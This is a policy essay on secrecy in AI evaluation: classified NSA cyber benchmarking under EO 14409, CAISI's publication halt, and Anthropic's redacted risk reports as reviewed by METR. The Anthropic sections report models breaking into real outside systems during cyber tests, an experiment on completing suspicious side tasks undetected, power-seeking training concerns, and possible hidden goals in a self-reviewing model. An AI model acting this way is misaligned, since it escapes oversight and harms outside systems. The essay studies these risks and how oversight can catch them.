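The agencies could usefully add a short table listing each subject or major judgment they had dropped since the previous year, with the reason. They published a similar comparison alongside the 2007 Iran estimate, and the watchdog for Afghan reconstruction showed that an office can list what it has withheld without revealing the facts themselves. Unlike a fixed list, the table would keep up with new subjects as they entered the report. With such a table, Gabbard's office would also have had to explain in writing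 why it dropped the line about whether Iran was building a bomb. It may have had a respectable reason, since the 2025 passage also described the position of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who died on the first day of the war.

Either reform would need enforcement. If Warner is right, the law already required the election briefings that Congress didn't get. The committees can hold hearings, block nominations or withhold money, but the majority party, which in March 2026 was the President's, decides whether to use most of these powers. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026), a former CIA analyst whom the Trump administration fired from the National Security Council staff urges the new Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies.

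## Classified federal testing of AI models since June 2026

In the earlier cases, officials kept secrets about foreign governments, wars and their own spending. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for judging the most capable AI models, which private companies make and sell. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so most of this testing has no public version to compare with the classified one.

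### What Executive Order 14409 requires

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order is about protecting computer systems from hackers who use AI. Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave several agencies until August 1 to set up a classified test and a voluntary scheme for companies.

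The test is a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring different models.) The agencies also had to choose the score, or other threshold, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define that term any further. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), General Joshua Rudd, makes the decision. He has to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but doesn't need their agreement.

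The order isn't quite clear about what he decides. It assigns him "such a determination" just after mentioning the threshold, so read literally, it only has him set the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the clause to mean he also decides whether each model has crossed it. That is probably how it will work, since the order doesn't give the job to any other official.

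Under the voluntary scheme, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is over the threshold. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help it choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before its public release. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

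The order provides only for the agencies to share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and doesn't mention sharing them with Congress, customers or the public. Officials decide what is appropriate, so a company may never learn how its own model did, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. The order calls only the benchmarking process "classified", but the results could easily become classified too, because classification markings carry over into summaries. A company might then need staff with security clearances to read an assessment of its own product.

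Companies also have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warned in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The order does not make the NSA's assessment depend on the developer's consent, and the agency could test a model that is already on sale. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may influence how other developers respond when officials ask for early access.

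### The halt to public evaluations

The government already had a civilian unit for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies implemented the order. Companies would keep submitting models.

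The Standing says that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by then. ExecutiveGov (2026) gives the same figure for completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. This is much more plausible, because NIST's online news list shows only a few reports on particular models. Most of these were about Chinese models, including reports on DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026. NIST also had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these had never provided for public transparency. The public therefore lost a small number of useful reports, and had never been able to read most of the evaluations.

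On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and didn't ask the two officials to undo the order, but he did ask them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

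CAISI resumed publishing three weeks later, on July 17, with an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It then published reports on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. As of early December, NIST's list showed no assessment devoted to an American model since the halt.

The GLM-5.2 report did contain a good deal about American models, because CAISI used them for comparison. The full text, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), includes these cyber scores, in percent:

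| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

In ExploitBench, a model gets a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. CAISI, a government agency, ran both tests with the American companies' system-level safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. It published unclassified cyber scores for named American models six weeks after Trump ordered a classified test of cyber capabilities.

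The next report was less informative. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 performed well below the latest frontier models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for unnamed top American models. Officials may have left out the names because they had become more cautious in the week between the two reports, because the British had different rules, or because some of the models were not yet public.

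There are innocent reasons for publishing more about Chinese models than American ones. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, the numbers that make up the trained model, so CAISI could download it and run it on its own servers without anyone's permission. American developers often hand over unreleased models and expect confidentiality. But the remit of the centre, now called CAISSI, also covers American models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the centre will lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, though an unclassified evaluation doesn't have to be made public.

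### The framework the White House withheld

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but that the White House refused to disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The order requires confidentiality for the models that companies hand over, but it doesn't classify the framework itself. A document explaining how to submit a model and how long the government may keep it would not obviously reveal anything about the tests.

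A White House official told Axios that "discussions with industry about next steps are underway", as quoted in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Those discussions might explain a short delay, but they aren't a security reason for withholding a finished document. Campus Technology gave its own reason for secrecy, which is that detailed tests of hacking ability could give attackers a roadmap. That is a good reason to protect the benchmark, but not to withhold the framework.

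Campus Technology cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent the White House joint comments. The companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Either the draft wasn't classified, or everyone who read it had a security clearance.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were mostly left out of the preview. It also reported that a coalition of groups on the left and right had demanded publication. The framework reportedly doesn't apply to open models at all. That could soon be a serious gap, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

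The NSA has also disclosed little. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed a freedom of information request for the framework and then sued federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Within days the government had handed over 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) and found nearly everything of interest blacked out. He could report little beyond the names of two officials involved, Kratsios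 and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. Protect Democracy said it would keep pressing for the framework in court.

By contrast, the Biden administration published its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and put the sensitive material in a classified annex, so readers could see the policy and knew that part of it was secret.

### The case for secret tests

AI developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions in a published test. The model then scores well without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for the government, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

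The GLM-5.2 report has a possible example. Z.ai claimed that its model scored between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. The tests may also have measured different skills, but officials have good reason to want questions that no developer has seen.

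A developer might also want its model to score low. If it knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model, it could adjust the model, or how it presented the model for testing, to fall just short. This is a reason to keep the exact threshold secret as well as the questions.

The other main argument for classifying the benchmark is that foreign hackers who knew which kinds of attack the NSA's tests covered could work out which ones the government might miss. Hickok (2026), a strong critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classification helps to prevent this, and objects mainly to how much else is hidden along with the benchmark.

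These arguments are much weaker for results. Scale kept the data for its chemistry test private but announced that the test had 600 questions, that it had tried the test on about 30 frontier models, and that the best ones got roughly 67 percent right. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report likewise described a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests and gave the rate at which models complied. NIST is also still publishing advice on methods. In November it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

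Results can be sensitive too. A ranking of American models by their ability to write attacks could help criminals choose which one to use and foreign spies choose which one to steal. But CAISI's July report had included such a comparison of models already on sale. The concern is more convincing for unreleased models, or for a weakness that a developer hasn't fixed yet.

### What the critics want to know

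Hickok complains that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and offers no way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. The missing summary matters most. When the 2026 annual threat assessment left out elections, legislators could notice the omission, but the order doesn't require the NSA to send them any comparable report.

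The complaint about the Government Accountability Office is weaker. The office works for Congress, so a president wouldn't normally give it assignments, and Congress can ask it for an audit regardless of the order. The order also leaves the freedom of information law in place, but officials can withhold properly classified records under that law, and Protect Democracy's 132 pages show how little a requester may get.

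Critics also object that one agency both writes the standard and applies it. The law firm Ropes & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision lies with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists worries more that if the NSA's test is badly designed, nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the access to notice.

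This is a realistic worry, because test scores depend heavily on how evaluators run the test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a special set of instructions from Z.ai. It also said that its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its setup differs. To check for errors, it reproduced some of the developer's own results. Outsiders can examine all of this because CAISI published it. A similar mistake in a classified test could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and the developer might have no way to show it.

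### The senators' request and the proposal for outside assessors

On August 3, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials asking for a public framework. According to Campus Technology, they wanted to know how the government would determine that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

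That format suits the questions well. Officials could explain who decides and how to appeal without revealing any test questions, and could put anything about the tests themselves in the annex. The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models might drive customers to Chinese ones. Two days after the letter, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The senators' deadline would have fallen on September 2, and CBS News reported eight days later that the framework was still secret.

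Congress has used the same format for its own work on AI. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models (2026) lists a classified annex after two public ones on its contents page, so readers know the annex exists, though the entry doesn't give its subject.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, independent organisations that do long-term research for the government, as outside assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria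 for becoming a trusted partner, which the order doesn't specify.

This would be better than letting the NSA check its own work, and the federation argues that the extra time and cost would be manageable. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. Their staff could tell the NSA that a test was flawed, but classification might prevent them from telling anyone else. To make their review useful to the public, the government would also have to let them publish a short unclassified statement on whether the test was sound and whether the NSA had applied it consistently.

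## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already writes full AI safety reports, removes some passages for the public versions, and lets a few outsiders read both. Anthropic itself decides most of what to withhold because the reports, unlike the results of the new federal tests, aren't government documents. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much of the outside reading. It has mostly accepted the redactions it examined, but it hasn't judged everything that Anthropic left out.

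### What Anthropic may withhold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards, and the evidence about the dangers, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

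The policy lists four reasons for removing material from the public version:

- legal compliance, which covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations;
- intellectual property, including trade secrets and "other confidential business information";
- public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm;
- the privacy of individuals.

The policy introduces its list of reasons for redaction with "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic can also redact for other reasons. Unlike the American classification rules, the policy doesn't ban withholding something just to avoid embarrassment, although it does promise "direct, candid, and informative" reports.

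Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be "very high-level". It added the disclosure requirement to the policy in July and says its previous Risk Report already met it. Marking redactions has an advantage over publishing a separate summary, such as the 2002 white paper on Iraq, because readers at least know where to ask questions.

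At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July, Anthropic had promised in its policy to give all of them the full text, but it decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It acknowledged that this information might be "material to our risk assessment". Most employees may therefore lack information that affects how dangerous the company thinks its models are.

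The policy relies partly on employees who read the unredacted report to notice if the public version is misleading. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. They are in a better position than a senator who has read a classified annex and can't discuss it. But they still have to challenge their own employer, and they can't publish the redacted passage to prove their point.

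### When an outsider must read the full text

Anthropic has to commission a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That would happen if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the official in charge of the policy can decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

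Below the capability threshold, then, Anthropic could publish a report too heavily redacted for the public to assess without having to get an outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors, can close this gap. Since April 29, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or particular sections of any Risk Report, and to approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. However, the review may be private, in which case the public might learn nothing from it.

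The terms of a full review are fairly strong. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic may redact their copy only where the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it, not just because a passage is sensitive. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

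The company can split a report among several reviewers as long as at least one of them sees each section. That makes sense for a document covering both biological weapons and automated research, but it could mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole report.

### METR's review of the redactions for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic first tried this arrangement in 2025, in a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the work people gave them. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team the redacted passages and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were justified. METR had drafts with and without the redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

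In February 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) responded on March 12 with two reviews, one of the original report and one of a revised draft. The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), judges the redactions by four criteria, which also appear in Anthropic's policy:

1. **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
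2. **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the public reasons for removing it.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report.

There were five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted these labels but noted that one of the passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety. METR would have changed that label to "public safety and operational security reasons", which would have made clear that the company was also protecting its own operations.

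METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. Overall, the redacted text "did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions".

That last finding is the most useful one for an outsider because it means that someone reading only the public report wasn't missing the main reason to believe or doubt it. Few of the government cases produced anything like it, and the Senate's comparison of the two Iraq texts came out only after the invasion.

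### Information that never reached the report

METR's judgment covered only the five redacted passages. Anthropic had also privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some answers contained information that wasn't in even the full risk report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included that information.

Some of this information affected METR's views. One concern was that the tasks used to train the model might reward seeking power. METR first rated this a significant issue, then downgraded it to minor after Anthropic sent further results. METR disclosed that Anthropic's automated check had failed on 4 percent of the training environments, and that Anthropic staff had then done a basic review of those.

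In another case, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6's true score was probably lower than the published one. The experiment measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without being noticed, so a lower score was reassuring. But the disclosure also made METR slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments contained uncaught errors.

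The public learned of these two points only because METR included them in its review. Redaction rules wouldn't have revealed either one, since a company doesn't have to mark information it never included. The review also improved Anthropic's report. After the company revised its draft, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

Anthropic and METR also had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. METR rephrased one minor point that would have revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and said that the missing detail didn't support any of its major conclusions. Throughout the process, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

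### A missing appendix and a missing incident

Anthropic's first full Risk Report, published in February 2026, covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. Its table of contents has an entry reading "[Appendix redacted]", and the next part of the report starts on the same page. Readers can tell that an appendix exists, but not its length or subject.

The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14. It includes a short section on the new redaction rules and, more unusually, a review by one of the company's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the review, which took 24 minutes. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and staff messages, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

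Its review began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend) candid and largely faithful. But it criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", the repeated failure of a system for keeping certain data out of training, and Anthropic's decision to redact in full an incident that the model ranked among the most informative about alignment. It wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstract version of the incident and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

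Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and said that with more time the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. According to The Next Web, this reply didn't extend to the third criticism, and the incident stayed out of the report. A full redaction might still be right if even an outline would expose a security flaw or another organisation's secrets. But a company that agrees it has removed something important should explain why it couldn't include a shorter description.

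Mythos 5 had a more direct conflict of interest than its own statement suggests, because the misalignment section concentrated on it and one other model. A model with hidden goals might well give a reassuring account of itself, so Mythos 5's general praise for the section is weak evidence. Its criticisms deserve more weight because they go against the interests of both the model and the company, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, set the question and controlled publication. Outsiders also can't check whether the incident was as informative as the model claimed.

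Even so, readers of the review learned that the missing passage described an incident related to alignment and that someone who had read the full text considered it important, which an ordinary redaction mark wouldn't have shown. The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It didn't identify those people or their departments, but the 2026 threat assessment from the US intelligence agencies recorded no dissent.

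In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was grateful for how much Anthropic had chosen to reveal, some of it alarming. He thought moderately well of the report, provided that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". The redaction rules only partly address that worry, because they let readers see when Anthropic has cut a passage but not when its staff have left a subject out of the draft.

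Sometimes the company doesn't know that its report is missing anything. In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure of its biological safeguards that had lasted eleven months and was still going on when it published the February report. That report hadn't considered the systems where the failure occurred, so Anthropic went back and raised its February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". Neither the full nor the public version of the February report included the problem, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed it.

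### The outside reviews of the August report

According to The Next Web, the Trust had not asked for an external review when the August report came out. METR later reviewed two sections of the report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on October 20, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) followed on November 5. The table compares the terms of these reviews with those of the March review.

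| Review | Part covered | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | Whole sabotage report | Unredacted report, draft internal review, private answers | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one point |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Misalignment section | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction; no redactions made |
| METR, November | Automated research section | Private version and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information; METR could disclose that it had happened |

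The October review was the weakest of the three. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight" and had only the internal report to work from. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning but, unlike the Senate investigators who reviewed the Iraq intelligence, couldn't examine the underlying records. They explained that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced better access for independent evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future.

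The November terms were much better because they let METR reveal whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers of METR's review can therefore judge roughly how much of the argument rests on secret evidence, which readers of the House's 2024 report on Havana syndrome couldn't do.

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Such disagreements also matter for redaction, because outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Next Web reports Anthropic as saying that Claude had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

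METR has published harsher findings. In May, METR (2026) released a review of the February report's section on automated research. In the original version, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" that the risk was very low. This is good evidence that Anthropic's consent hasn't made METR a lenient reviewer. METR's evidence included private material from its earlier work on Opus 4.6, so repeated access seems to have made it a better-informed critic.

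Review of the reports is still patchy. The two reviews of the August report didn't deal with its section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards had failed for a long time. One review appeared more than nine weeks after the report and the other almost twelve, when most of the press coverage was over. A full review under Anthropic's policy would have covered every section, with a target of 30 days.

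### One report on four companies

METR has also written the main report itself, as a pilot project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. The four companies gave METR non-public information and negotiated redactions.

The arrangement resembles the one between the American military and SIGAR, the watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. An outside author can choose the questions and the emphasis, whereas a reviewer mostly has to respond to what a company has already written. METR could also study four developers in the same period, which no single developer could have done.

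The public version's only statement about redactions is that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies "was important to our conclusions". This helps readers decide whether to trust those conclusions, but a company might have removed a detail that didn't affect METR's overall view and would still have mattered to its customers or to a regulator comparing it with its rivals. The statement also gives no reasons for the redactions, unlike the footnotes in the Opus 4.6 report or SIGAR's table of restricted Afghan data.

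### Reviewers who need the company's consent

All these reviews depended on companies agreeing to them. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could have declined to take part in the Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic has publicly committed to its rules, but it can change them with its board's approval after consulting the Trust. It did so in July, when it reduced the number of employees entitled to the full text. It must publish each change, so outsiders can at least see when a rule gets weaker.

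*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credited the Risk Reports with increasing transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". METR's access reduces that reliance but does not end it. Reviewers can ask for more documents, but they usually have to know roughly what to ask for, and the company's staff decide where to search.

Outside review can still lead Anthropic to find things it had missed. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

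Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and occurred in January 2026, the month before the sabotage report on that model. Neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review of it could have accounted for the incident, because nobody had found it yet.

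## Would classified annexes to AI safety reports preserve public accountability?

METR read Anthropic's unpublished evidence only because the company agreed to share it. Congress could instead require every large developer to put such evidence in a nonpublic annex for officials. Officials would learn more, but the public would benefit only if an independent reviewer read both the annex and the public report and could say whether the report was fair. Most of these annexes should be confidential rather than classified. Classification is hard to apply to a company's own research, and it would shut out many of the people best placed to notice a misleading public report.

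### What the government can classify

A company can't classify its own safety report. The Congressional Research Service explains that under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer could still withhold an appendix as a trade secret.

The government can classify results it produces itself. If the National Security Agency runs its secret cyber benchmark on a model, it can classify the score, and any annex that repeats the score must carry the same marking. An agency could also pay a contractor to test a model and then classify what the contractor found. Neither step would make the developer's own tests secret, even if those tests supported the same conclusion.

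The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data", which includes how to design and make nuclear weapons, and officials have long treated such data as secret from the moment anyone produces it. It is unclear how far this binds private citizens. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The Act might cover a transcript in which a model correctly explains part of a warhead design, but it would be much harder to apply to a finding that the model's safeguards against nuclear questions don't work.

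The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep some patent applications secret, but it doesn't apply to safety reports. The Congressional Research Service describes this power as covering inventions in which the government has an ownership interest, though the Act also allows secrecy orders on private inventions.

Giving an agency a copy of a report probably wouldn't let the government classify it either, because the company could still publish its own copy, so the government would hardly control the information. Congress could pass a new secrecy law for AI, as it did for nuclear weapons. But a law that let officials classify private safety research would face the same free-speech objection raised in the *Progressive* case, which the courts never fully settled.

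### When a trade secret becomes a state secret

A developer can publish its own trade secrets whenever it likes, but only the government can release classified information, so a company's executives couldn't answer a journalist's question about a classified annex even if they wanted to.

Classifying an annex would also raise the risks for employees who disclose what it contains. Someone who leaks a trade secret may face a lawsuit and sometimes prosecution, but federal law protects an employee who shares the secret in confidence with an official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. An employee with classified information may share it only with someone who has the right clearance and a need to know. Contractors who break the rules can lose their access or their jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some disclosures are crimes.

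Fewer people could read a classified annex, because security clearances generally go to American citizens and AI companies employ many researchers from other countries. A classified version of Anthropic's Risk Report would exclude any current internal readers without a clearance, possibly including people who ran the tests.

Classification offers the public some protections that trade secrecy lacks. It has an end date, whereas a trade secret can last as long as its owner manages to keep it, and officials are barred from classifying information to hide embarrassment. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can order the release of information that an agency has classified in violation of the rules. Someone who requests a classified record under the Freedom of Information Act can also ask a judge to decide whether officials classified it properly, although in practice judges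 are reluctant to second-guess the executive branch on national security.

### What developers may withhold under current rules

AI laws already let developers keep parts of their safety reports secret without classifying anything. The table compares the main rules. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has separate rules for reports by developers and reports by outside assessors.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What may stay out of the public text | What the public text must say about it |
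|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | What is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | The character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | No specific duty to mark removals |
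| FRONTIER Act, developers' reports | House bill | "a trade secret, the risk-prevention mechanisms, or the cybersecurity, of such developer"; also public safety, national security and legal compliance | "the character of such redaction and a justification for such redaction" |
| FRONTIER Act, assessors' reports | House bill | What is "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or privacy | "the character and justification of any redactions or omitted material" |

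New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue over $500 million to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

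The EU code comes closest to the national-security practice of writing two separate texts. Developers who sign it send a full model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The Commission can therefore know much more than the public, and since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself and fine their developers. Voters and outside scientists have to trust the company's summary, and trust the Commission to act if that summary is misleading.

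The most worrying ground for secrecy in the FRONTIER Act is "risk-prevention mechanisms", because safety reports are largely about such mechanisms. A developer has good reason to hide the exact rules of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. But it could cite the same ground to hide how often the filter fails, which is what outsiders most need to know. California's law doesn't list this ground, and neither does the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the official summary of an earlier draft of the federal bill.

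### How the FRONTIER Act would use annexes

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as a broad bipartisan proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July the sponsors turned its rules on frontier models into a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which has five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In late August another member was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

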